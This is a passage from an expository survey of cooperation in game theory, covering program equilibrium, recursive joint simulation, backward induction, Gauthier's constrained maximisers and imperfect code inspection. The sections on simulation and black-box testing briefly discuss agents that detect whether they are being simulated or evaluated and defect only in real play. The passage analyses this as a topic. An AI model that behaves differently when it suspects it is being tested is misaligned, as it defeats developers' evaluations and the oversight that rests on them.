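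If the players know the limit, a player who sees three outcomes knows it is real and defects. A player who sees two outcomes can work out that, if it is in a simulation, the real players will defect whatever it does, so it has no reason to cooperate either. The same reasoning applies to players who see one outcome or none, as in a repeated game with a known last round. Always running the maximum number of simulations doesn't help, because the real players then always know they are real.

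The chance of a further simulation can vary, though. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for each simulation and eventually loses patience. The rounds of the equivalent repeated game then have a different pattern of weights. Grim trigger still works in the running example if the chance of another simulation is at least 1/3 no matter how many have already run.

### When each program runs its own simulations

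The joint device shows all players the same simulations, but in a program game each program has to run its own. *Robust program equilibrium* gives a general method for turning strategies for repeated games into programs for a single play. The method applies to strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. With probability ε, the program makes the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it runs the other program and responds to the result as the strategy would respond to the other player's last move.

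Applying this method to tit for tat produces the simulating program described earlier, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as tit for tat. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the program loses 1 with probability ε. Oesterheld's upper limit of 2/3 for ε means that the program must simulate its opponent with probability at least 1/3, the same critical value as before.

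Grim trigger depends on the whole history, so it doesn't fit this method. The method also doesn't extend easily to three players, where a program may need to simulate both opponents. If each program runs two others, and each of those runs two more, simulations can multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues show that with ε = 0.1, this process would finish at most one time in nine.

The solution is to control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program starts with a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The count is two, so the program acts as if it were in the third round. To reconstruct the second round, it runs all the programs with the list starting at 0.35. For the first round, it starts the list at 0.04, and the simulated programs act immediately.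 This gives the program a full history, and the simulations stop because each one receives a shorter list. Many simulations are duplicates, so the program has to store and reuse results to keep the expected running time finite.

If all the programs start with the same list of random numbers, they act as if they were in the same round and see the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for this case. The shared numbers also let the programs coordinate their actions, so they can reach payoffs such as (5, 5) in fight-or-relinquish. Cooper and colleagues describe such programs as roughly a decentralised version of the joint simulation device.

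Without a shared list of random numbers, each program simulates a different history, so a defection may appear in one program's simulation but not in another's. This doesn't matter in the running example, where each player's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one depending on its own action and the other on the other player's. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games of this kind, even when the programs share no random numbers.

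In other games, a player may profit by defecting some of the time. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second. Money sent doubles to $6, and the second player can keep it all or return $4. Suppose the second player's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, and the first player's program sends the money only if a simulation shows the second returning $4. The program's choice in the simulation is independent of its choice in the actual game, so it still keeps everything in a quarter of the cases where the first player sends the money. The second player averages 0.75 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) = $2.25, which is more than the $2 from always returning $4.

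The first player can prevent this by running the other program twice, with separate random numbers, and sending the money only if both runs return $4. The second player's average then falls to about $1.69. The repeated runs cause no halting problem here because the second player's program doesn't need to simulate anyone.

Repeated runs don't solve the problem in every game. In another of their examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case each pirate gets 9. Suppose one pirate defects three quarters of the time. If each of the others independently notices this with probability 3/4, both hire a lawyer only nine times in sixteen. The defector then averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. With a shared list, the other two would notice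 at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game.

The players could create a shared list by each putting a random number in their program and having the programs combine them, as in a jointly controlled lottery. But a number of finite length can generate only finitely many lists, which again sets a maximum depth. A program that detected it had reached that depth could conclude that it was not being simulated and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long random numbers would make this too difficult to exploit.

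### Programs that do not simulate

The equivalence doesn't extend to every form of code inspection. CliqueBot, which compares texts, and DupocBot, which searches for a proof, have no counterpart of *p*. DupocBot does limit the length of proofs, but the limit has to be long enough for the proof to fit, regardless of the temptation to defect. With joint simulation, a larger temptation requires a higher *p* and so more simulations, whereas two CliqueBots still only have to compare their texts. CliqueBots can also solve the pirates' problem without shared random numbers, since both of the others can read that the defector's text is different.

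Players in a joint simulation learn only about each other's behaviour, as Kovarik and colleagues point out, so they can't imitate CliqueBot. Kovarik and colleagues also note that in most work on program games, the players are the people who submit the programs. In joint simulation, the simulated agents are themselves players who weigh the payoffs whenever they act, so it matters again whether a player would carry out a punishment, as it does in a repeated game.

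### Whether a player could tell that it is real

The equivalence holds only if the players cannot tell a simulation from reality. A player that recognised reality would defect there, as it does with a single simulation. Kovarik and colleagues discuss two versions of the objection that players might be able to tell the difference.

One objection is that a simulation can't, even in principle, be indistinguishable from reality. Perhaps simulated consciousness isn't real consciousness, and an agent can tell whether it is conscious, so it could tell whether it is in a simulation. One reply is that an AI agent receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same bits. Even if some advanced AI could always tell the difference, simpler agents could not. Developers already test these simpler agents in simulations that the agents can't distinguish from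 actual use.

Kovarik and colleagues take more seriously the practical objection that a capable agent might be able to expose a simulation by performing a randomly chosen experiment. They reply that this depends on how much the agent interacts with the world. In their example, Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did too. They authorise Cecile, whom they both trust, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives her a program that reads the results of earlier simulations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the recursive procedure and donates the final amounts. As long as her computer is secure, the programs receive nothing that could reveal whether they are in a simulation.

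The task becomes much harder if the programs have to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, because Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with the amount of interaction, and leave the method's limits open. Even in the simple case, Alice and Bob have to trust Cecile to run the procedure honestly, though Kovarik and colleagues suggest cryptography might let the players run it together without her.

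## Cooperation when the interaction is known to be the last

Repeated play deters defection only through what may happen afterwards: a later round, a later partner or, in recursive joint simulation, the chance that other players are waiting to see the outcome. None of these deters a player in a final interaction, which the players know to be the last and after which no one can reward or punish them for what they did. A known last round can also remove cooperation from all the rounds before it.

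### How a known end removes cooperation from every round

Suppose Row and Column will play the running example exactly ten times, both know this, and neither discounts the future. If they cooperate throughout, each gets 20.

Backward induction works from the end of the game to the beginning. In round 10, Row gains 1 by defecting, whatever Column does and whatever happened earlier. The same is true of Column, so both defect. In round 9, Row would have a reason to cooperate only if this made Column more likely to cooperate in round 10. But Column will defect in round 10 in any case, so Row gains 1 by defecting in round 9 too. The same argument then applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Both players defect ten times and get 0.

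The next table shows the incentive at each step. Each player plans to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on, but starts defecting earlier if the other player defects.

| Both start defecting in | Total for each | Total for a player who starts one round earlier |
|---|---|---|
| No round | 20 | 21 |
| Round 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Round 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 0 | – |

Moving first always gains a player 1, but if both move, each loses 2.

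Even threats that the players would not want to carry out cannot stop this process. Rasmusen points out that constant defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium outcome, as well as its only subgame perfect one. To see why, suppose there were an equilibrium with some cooperation, and that Row was the last to cooperate, in round 7. Row then gets 0 in rounds 8 to 10. Row would gain 1 by defecting in round 7, and Column could not push Row's later payoffs below 0. Row would therefore defect in round 7, so this could not be an equilibrium.

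The further back the induction goes, the more it assumes about what the players believe. In round 10, Row needs to know only its own payoffs. In round 9, Row must also be confident that Column will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9. In round 8, Row must be confident that Column is equally confident about Row, and each earlier round adds another layer. A player without this confidence may do far better by cooperating. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, defecting from the start yields 3, while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting yields 21.

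### Ways around the induction

Backward induction works only if the last round turns out the same way whatever happened before. In 1985 Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed that it can fail if the stage game has several equilibria. Their 1996 paper, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, restates the condition as each player having two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. Two patient players can then get close to any feasible payoffs above their minmax values if the game is long enough.

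Suppose the running example had a third action, joining a venture, which gives each player 1.5 if both join and gives both 0 if only one does. Mutual defection and mutual joining are then both equilibria of a single play. The players can agree to cooperate for nine rounds and join in the tenth, but to defect for the rest of the game if anyone defects. A player who defects in round 9 gains 1 but loses 1.5 in round 10, so neither defects. In round 10 they join because joining is the best reply to joining. If they had agreed to cooperate in that round instead, they would defect. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players have no better final-round outcome to withhold as punishment for an earlier defection.

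*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) keeps the payoffs the same but changes what the players believe. Column thinks there is a small probability *q* that Row is a reciprocator, who can play only tit for tat. If Row departs from tit for tat, Column learns that Row is an ordinary self-interested player, and by backward induction both defect in every remaining round. Row therefore gets at most 3 from that round onward by defecting first. Column can cooperate until Row defects. With *n* rounds left, this yields 2*n* against a reciprocator and at worst −1 against anyone else, so Column expects at least 2*qn* − 1. If *q* is 0.1 and 50 rounds remain, that is at least 9. A self-interested Row can share in these gains by behaving like a reciprocator, and does so until the end is near.

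Kreps and colleagues prove a limit on how early defection can start. With the payoffs of the running example, this means both players cooperate as long as more than 3 + 5/*q* rounds remain, provided they don't settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for both. For *q* = 0.1 the limit is 53 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they cooperate in at least the first 947. Kreps and colleagues note that the limit is loose. It doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game unless *q* exceeds 5/7.

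Cooperation can occur even when Column has no doubt about Row. Suppose Column knows that Row is not a reciprocator, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then imitates a reciprocator to try to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because this is profitable. Doubts about payoffs support cooperation less reliably. If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end, but there are also equilibria in which they never cooperate. If only one player is in doubt, both always defect.

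A third escape is to limit the strategies players can carry out. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) represents each strategy as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states in response to the other player's actions. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs at least ten, because it has to count the rounds. If both players are limited to nine states, it is an equilibrium for both to play grim trigger. A player who defects against grim trigger must do so by round 9, which earns at most 16 + 3 = 19, less than the 20 from cooperating throughout.

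Cooperation can survive much looser limits on machine size than this. According to Neyman's later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, machines whose size grows as a fixed power of the number of rounds can sustain nearly full cooperation on average if the game is long enough. But if the permitted size grows exponentially at a high enough rate, every equilibrium is one that unrestricted players could also reach, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection.

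Cooperation can also arise when other assumptions are relaxed. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the game's length is enough to allow it. In 1980 Roy Radner considered players who are satisfied with a payoff close to the best they could get. In the ten-round game, such a player might accept a payoff of 20 instead of 21.

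None of these escapes gives a self-interested, unrestricted player a reason to cooperate in what they know is the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting in that round yields a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whether the partner is a reciprocator, a machine or anyone else, so beliefs about the partner don't change the best choice. Cooperation in the last round always comes from a player who can't count as far as that round, doesn't know it has arrived, has different motives or isn't trying to maximize their payoff.

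### What people do when they know the end

Early experiments disagreed about whether people learn to defect sooner. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that mutual defection set in earlier as participants gained experience. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reciprocator theory directly and found that the first defection came later with experience. In their ten-round games, first-round cooperation rose from 36% to 86% between the first game and the last, while final-round cooperation fell from 14% to 0%.

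Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one to explain the disagreement. Students in New York played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner, and knew whether the games lasted four or eight rounds. In both versions of the game, each player received 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the "easy" version, a lone defector received 63 and the cooperating partner 22. In the "difficult" version, they received 87 and 5.

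The second column of the table shows the probability a player must assign to the partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be as good as always defecting. The other columns show cooperation rates in the first 15 games and in later games.

| Version and length | Probability required | First round, early → late games | Last round, early → late games |
|---|---|---|---|
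| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the required probability would be the same in the two middle rows, and first-round cooperation in those two conditions did not differ significantly. If people cooperated in long games because they can't reason back through many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain if the partner reciprocates. In the ten-round running example, the required probability is only 1/18.

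Two kinds of learning explain the conflicting results. Beginners switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most came to cooperate until a chosen round, unless their partner defected first, and to defect from then on. In the easy eight-round games, the share of play that fitted this pattern rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Early cooperation increased as a result, but pairs who began by cooperating stopped sooner. Among pairs who cooperated at all, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

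To estimate how long cooperation would last, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four conditions. In the easy eight-round condition, it was still declining slowly when the simulation ended, and by then it was common only in the early rounds.

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 online participants each play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier each day for about a week, after which the daily changes were no longer significant. Thirty-six participants almost never defected first, even in the final round, and they earned less than the others on every day after the first.

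These 36 people cooperated in rounds they knew to be final, even though defecting would have earned them more. Repetition can't explain this, but their behavior supports the belief that Kreps and colleagues attribute to Column, since a large minority of participants really were reciprocators. The proportion may differ elsewhere, because cooperation was unusually high from the first day and participants could have worked out that they would meet the same people again, though anonymously.

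### Readable programs in round ten

Suppose that Row and Column choose their own actions for nine rounds, but submit programs for round 10. If both submit CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 2 in that round. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 0.

This undermines the first step of the induction. Defection was better in round 10 because Row's choice couldn't affect Column's action in the same round. With readable programs, Row's choice can affect that action, so the players don't need a later round to deter defection.

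Round 10 now has a second equilibrium, in which both players submit programs that always defect. It therefore meets Benoît and Krishna's condition, so inspection in that round alone can support cooperation in the previous nine. The players agree to submit CliqueBot in round 10 if both have cooperated until then, and programs that always defect otherwise. Over the last two rounds, defecting in round 9 then gives Row 3 + 0 = 3, while cooperating gives 2 + 2 = 4. Row does even worse by defecting earlier. If the players discount, they need a δ of at least 1/2 to keep to the agreement in round 9. If they submitted new programs in every round, they could cooperate at any δ.

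Each player could instead submit one program before round 1 to play all ten rounds. A program that cooperates until round 10 and then defects has a different text from the agreed one, so the other program can defect in every round. The deviator then gets a total of at most 0 instead of 20.

Two strangers who meet only once are in the same position as players in round 10, except that they have no shared past. They may also have had no chance to agree on the wording of CliqueBot. Programs that search for a proof or simulate each other can still cooperate when their wording differs, as long as each player expects the other to submit such a program.

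### Four situations without an effective future

Later play can't deter defection in a known last round, and it can also fail to do so in other situations. The players may never meet again and leave no record for others to consult. They may have a future together but give it little weight. Or a single defection may be worth more to a player than the whole future relationship.

As an example of the last case, suppose two trading partners with a δ of 0.9 each expect to get 2 in every round. Their later rounds are worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18 to each of them. One day Row is holding goods for Column and could gain 100 by keeping them. Row would give up 2 now and 18 later, for a net gain of 80. The table compares this with the other cases, using payoffs from the running example except for the temptation of 100.

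| Situation | Gain from defecting now | Most that later play can take away | Row's payoff if Column submits CliqueBot: same program / defecting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round | 1 | 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Stranger, no record | 1 | 0 | 2 / 0 |
| δ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 / 0 |
| Temptation of 100, δ = 0.9 | 98 | 18 | 2 / 0 |

The last column is the same in every row because a defecting program is never matched with a cooperating one, so Row can't collect the temptation payoff. In the trading example, this requires Column's program to read Row's program while it can still withhold the goods.

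Backward induction can rule out cooperation even in a game with no last round, if players eventually discount the future too heavily. Benoît and Krishna describe an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor δ starts high and gradually falls towards 1/2. With R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, cooperation is possible if T is 4, because grim trigger then requires a δ of 1/2, and the discount factor always stays above 1/2. If T is 5, grim trigger requires a δ of 0.6. The discount factor eventually falls below this value, which makes cooperation impossible from then on. Backward induction then rules it out in all earlier rounds, so the players defect throughout.

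Inspection removes the profit from exploiting a cooperator, but each player must still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because the worst a program can do in the running example is to answer defection with defection. If Row were so much stronger than Column that mutual defection gave Row 5, Row would prefer that to the 2 from mutual cooperation, and reading Row's program in advance would not help Column.

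### Whether a program game is played only once

One objection is that having players choose programs avoids the problem instead of solving it. The programs act only after they are chosen, so the game has two stages and is no longer a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The program game is, by definition, a different game from the original. In the original game, each player chooses between two actions, and defection is strictly dominant. In the program game, each player chooses among many programs, and none is best against everything. If Column submits CliqueBot, Row should submit CliqueBot too, but if Column submits a program that always cooperates, Row should submit one that defects. A proof that cooperation is an equilibrium of the program game therefore doesn't show that it is rational in the original game.

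But the earlier stage is not an extra round of play, because the players receive payoffs only once and learn nothing in that stage that they could use against an opponent later. The dispute over the word "one-shot" therefore doesn't affect the practical claim that the players can cooperate without a future together.

Letting the players commit in advance isn't enough either. Rasmusen considers players who simultaneously bind themselves to complete strategies for a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. They still defect in every round, because each strategy can respond only to the other player's past moves. In another version, Row commits first and Column sees Row's plan before choosing. Row may commit to grim trigger, and Column then cooperates in every round except the last. Over ten rounds, Column gets 21 and Row gets 17. Row's plan is binding and visible, but it can't respond to Column's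 plan for round 10.

Kalai and colleagues also keep the original game available. They call a set of commitment devices voluntary if it includes, for every action, a neutral device that plays that action. The other side's device must respond the same way to every neutral device. A player who declines to commit can therefore still cooperate or defect in private, as in the ordinary game. Cooperation remains an equilibrium because a player who opts out faces a device that defects. Nobody has to force the players into the game with commitment devices, but someone has to provide the devices.

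### Whether a rational player would defect when the moment comes

A deeper objection is that Row, if rational, seems to have reason to defect when the time comes to act. Suppose Column's program has read Row's program and is about to cooperate. Row would now get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and it seems that Column should have foreseen that Row would want to defect.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer this objection without using machines. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser chooses whatever action benefits them most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem likely to do the same, even when defecting would benefit them more, and defects against everyone else. If everyone's disposition is transparent, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 0 whomever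 they meet. A purely self-interested person choosing between the two dispositions would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser. Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to adopt this disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

Gauthier didn't think that people are fully transparent, so he also worked out how well they must be able to judge each other. Let *c* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *m* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *e* the probability that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit one. With the payoffs of the running example, a constrained maximiser expects 2*cm* − (1 − *c*)*e* and a straightforward one expects 3*ce*. Being constrained is at least as good when

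*m*/*e* ≥ 1 + 1/(2*c*)

Mutual recognition must be at least twice as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and at least six times as likely if only one person in ten is.

The economist Ken Binmore, in *Playing Fair* (1994), objected that Gauthier had changed the game. Gauthier's argument assumes that people can bind themselves in advance to a way of behaving, and that others can see whether they have done so. If both are true, the players are choosing between visible commitments, and ordinary game theory already explains why they might cooperate. If people can't bind themselves, a player whom others have correctly read as cooperative can still defect at the last moment. Binmore doubted that people have either ability to the degree required, since nobody could bluff at poker if they did.

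Binmore's criticism is convincing when applied to people. Gauthier offers no mechanism that would stop a constrained maximiser from reconsidering, and choosing a disposition does not by itself remove the option to defect. But the criticism doesn't apply to program games, whose rules provide both things Binmore says are missing. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a rigorous way to implement conditional moves like those discussed by Howard and by the philosopher Peter Danielson, who had turned Gauthier's agents into programs. Howard credits Binmore with the idea behind such games, so Binmore's objection seems to be that they are treated as the prisoner's dilemma.

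Philosophers still dispute Gauthier's last step, from a rational disposition to a rational action. Derek Parfit had argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats no longer work on him. What he does under the drug is still irrational, even though taking it was rational. By the same reasoning, Row is right to submit CliqueBot, but cooperating would be a mistake if Row could still choose. Edward McClennen was closer to Gauthier, arguing in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational person can commit to a plan and keep to it without outside force, since people who can do this end up better off than those who can't.

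Players in a program game don't have to settle this question. Row makes only one decision, which program to submit, and CliqueBot is the better choice on purely selfish grounds. CliqueBot then compares two texts and acts without weighing the payoffs again. The question arises again if the submitted program is itself an agent that calculates what is best when it acts. Such an agent would defect once it knew that the action was real and final, as happens in recursive joint simulation when the players know the maximum depth. Cooperation survives only if the agent cannot reconsider or if McClennen is right about agents of its kind.

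### What has to hold the commitment in place

With inspection, players commit before they play, and something must keep the commitment in force until they have acted. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs doesn't have to carry out the actions they select. If the players carry out those actions themselves, each faces the original dilemma again and can gain 1 by disobeying the program.

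In a final interaction, fear of later retaliation can't keep the players to their commitment. They need a machine they can't interrupt, an enforceable contract, or a third party who controls the actions. The third party might be a firm that runs programs for many customers and would lose business if it let one of them cheat. Cooperation would then not require the two players to meet again, but it would still depend on the firm wanting future business from its other customers.

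If the players can replace their programs after the inspection, cooperation in the ten-round game unravels again. Both defect in round 10, like the spouses who could dismiss their lawyers. Neither can then deter a defection in round 9 by threatening to withhold cooperation in round 10, so both defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

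## What each mechanism must observe, and how each breaks down

Repetition, reputation and code inspection all depend on accurate observation, but of different things. In a repeated game, Column has to see what Row did in earlier rounds. With reputation, Column relies on what other people saw Row do, or say they saw. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, repeated play draws on one player's memory of another, while reputation draws on the collective memory of a group. With code inspection, Column's program has to predict from Row's program what Row is about to do. If Row replaces the program after the inspection, Row can defect safely because the inspected program no longer determines Row's move.

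A program contains more information than a record of actions, because it also specifies what Row would do in situations that never arise. However, it is usually harder to observe. A trader can tell whether the goods arrived, but rarely knows the rule the supplier followed in deciding to send them.

### When inspection misses some defectors

Suppose Column's program recognises a defecting program with probability *q* and otherwise mistakes it for a cooperative one. For now, assume it never makes the opposite mistake. If Row submits a defecting program, Row gets 0 with probability *q* and 3 with probability 1 − *q*. Submitting a cooperative program gives 2, so Row cooperates if

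2 ≥ 3(1 − *q*)

which means *q* ≥ 1/3. For other payoffs, the condition is *q* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), the same expression as the critical discount factor. The two match because a defector receives a mixture of T and P in both cases. Against grim trigger, T has a weight of 1 − δ in the defector's average payoff per round. Under imperfect inspection, T has a probability of 1 − *q*. For reputation to sustain cooperation, the chance of knowing a partner's score also has to exceed 1/3.

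The size of the temptation matters unless inspection is perfect. If T were 100, Column's program would have to recognise at least 98% of defecting programs. Row would choose the defecting program that is hardest to recognise, so the relevant *q* is the one for that program. If Column's program recognises 95% of crude defectors but only 20% of well-disguised ones, Row can expect 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from a disguised defector, and cooperation fails.

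Inspection can also raise false alarms. Suppose each program mistakes a cooperative program for a defecting one with probability *f*. Two players who both submit cooperative programs then each cooperate with probability 1 − *f*, and each expects 3(1 − *f*) − (1 − *f*) = 2(1 − *f*). Cooperation now requires

2(1 − *f*) ≥ 3(1 − *q*)

*q* has to be at least 0.4 when *f* = 0.1, and at least 0.5 when *f* = 0.25. A high detection rate doesn't help if the program flags cooperators as often as defectors. A program that flags 60% of each leaves a cooperator with 0.8 and a defector with 1.2.

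### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when players can deviate without any risk of detection. In their model, a program doesn't receive the other program's text. It receives a belief, meaning a list of programs that the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, there is a substitute program that

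- gives the opponent exactly the same belief as the original, and
- takes the chosen action when it receives that belief.

By the theorem described earlier, if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomisation produce only the original game's equilibrium outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, take any program equilibrium. Row could switch to a program that plays a best reply to the action Column's program takes, but looks the same to Column's program. Column's program would receive the same input as before, so it would take the same action. The programs were in equilibrium, so Row can't gain from the switch and must already have been playing a best reply. The same argument applies to Column.

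In the running example, one opaque player is enough to prevent cooperation. If only Row has undetectable deviations, the argument shows that Row defects in equilibrium. Column then gets −1 by cooperating but can guarantee at least 0 by always defecting, so Column defects too, however readable Column's program is.

In black-box testing, Column can't read Row's program but can run it on some test inputs. Row can submit a program that cooperates on every test input and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters defection only if the program can't distinguish test inputs from those in the actual interaction. They note that AI developers face this difficulty when a model detects that it is being evaluated.

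Even a little testing can deter defection if the program being tested can't distinguish a test from real play. Suppose Row's program defects at random with probability *d*, and Column tests it once and copies the result. Row gains *d* on average by cooperating less often, but Column also cooperates less often, which lowers Row's average payoff by 3*d*. So in the running example, a single test that Row's program can't recognise removes the gain from defecting.

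### How much transparency is enough

The theorem covers one extreme, and program games with full transparency cover the other. Duclaux and colleagues used a computer to explore the cases in between, with the payoffs of the running example. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and programs that always cooperate, always defect or simulate the opponent. They gave each program a belief concentrated on the programs most similar to the one its opponent had submitted.

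They measured similarity in two ways. Behavioural signals count how many of the eight possible opponents two programs would treat differently. Syntactic signals count the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. For both kinds of signal, the transparency level *t* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. With eight equally likely programs, a signal that reliably shows which of two groups of four the opponent belongs to gives a *t* of 1/3.

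Each program also has a caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, it cooperates only if its belief puts at least 0.8 probability on opponents it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues varied *t* in steps of 0.01 and computed all equilibria at each step. The table shows the lowest *t* at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
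| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation remained an equilibrium at every higher level of transparency. Programs with a caution level of 1 need full transparency because any weaker signal leaves some chance that the opponent is one they would not cooperate with. Signals based on similarity of code are enough at lower levels of transparency when programs are fairly trusting, while signals based on similarity of behaviour do better at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

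Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low behavioural transparency, where they cycled without settling.

The single threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. In some pairings, a program cooperates only if it can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search for a proof fails. Nobody knows whether such proofs are short enough, and the figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that they are not. If they are short enough, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it is also an equilibrium in separate ranges of low transparency. The thresholds are also low partly because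 none of the eight programs is a defector disguised as a particular cooperative program, which is what a player who wanted to cheat would submit.

### Mistakes in repeated play

Repeated play can tolerate much weaker detection than a single inspection, because a player who keeps defecting risks discovery in every round. Suppose Column uses grim trigger but notices each defection only with probability *q*, and there are no false alarms. Row gains 1 by defecting and risks losing 2 in every later round, so Row cooperates if

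*q* × 2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

At δ = 0.9, Column needs to notice only one defection in 18, whereas a single inspection has to catch one in three.

False alarms do more damage. Suppose δ is 0.9 and both players see the same alarm at the end of each round. It goes off with probability 0.9 if anyone defected and 0.1 if both cooperated. If the first alarm ends cooperation forever, the players average about 1.05 per round instead of 2. More patient players lose even more, averaging only 0.18 at δ = 0.99, because most of a long relationship comes after the first false alarm.

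The remedy is to forgive after one round of mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, this raises the average payoff to about 1.83 and still deters defection. An alarm reduces each player's later payoffs by about 1.65, and defecting raises the probability of an alarm by 0.8, so a defector gains 1 but loses an expected 1.32.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, applied this idea to cartels whose members are uncertain about demand. A firm that sees only the market price can't tell whether a low price means that demand is weak or that another member has secretly produced too much. In their model, the firms respond to a sufficiently low price with a price war of limited length and then return to collusion. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so weak demand triggers every price war, but cheating would be profitable if the firms stopped responding to low prices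 this way.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a general limit on what noisy observation can support. In any Nash equilibrium,

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ / (1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of what others observe. The gain and the other two quantities are averages over the whole game, and the limit holds whether players share their observations or see them privately. If a deviation doesn't affect what anyone observes, the right-hand side is 0, and players can do no better than in a single play where a mediator may recommend actions. In the prisoner's dilemma this means mutual defection, so the result is the repeated-game counterpart of the theorem on undetectable deviations.

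A longer future can compensate for low detectability, as long as detectability is not zero. If δ is only the chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ). A signal that is a hundredth as detectable therefore requires about a hundred times as many expected later rounds, if payoffs vary by the same amount.

The formula also shows why noisy observation makes some punishment unavoidable. If both players always cooperated, their payoffs would never vary, and the right-hand side would again be 0. But a player gains 1 by defecting in the running example, so full cooperation can't be an equilibrium if every signal can occur whether or not someone defects.

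### When the players see different things

When both players see the same signal, they can start and stop punishing together. Under private monitoring, each player receives a separate signal and doesn't know what the other saw. Suppose both players plan to cooperate for certain, and Row sees what looks like a defection. Row can conclude that the signal is wrong, since Column had no plan to defect. Column has probably noticed nothing and still plans to cooperate, so Row does best to ignore the signal. But if Row always ignores such signals, Column can defect without being punished.

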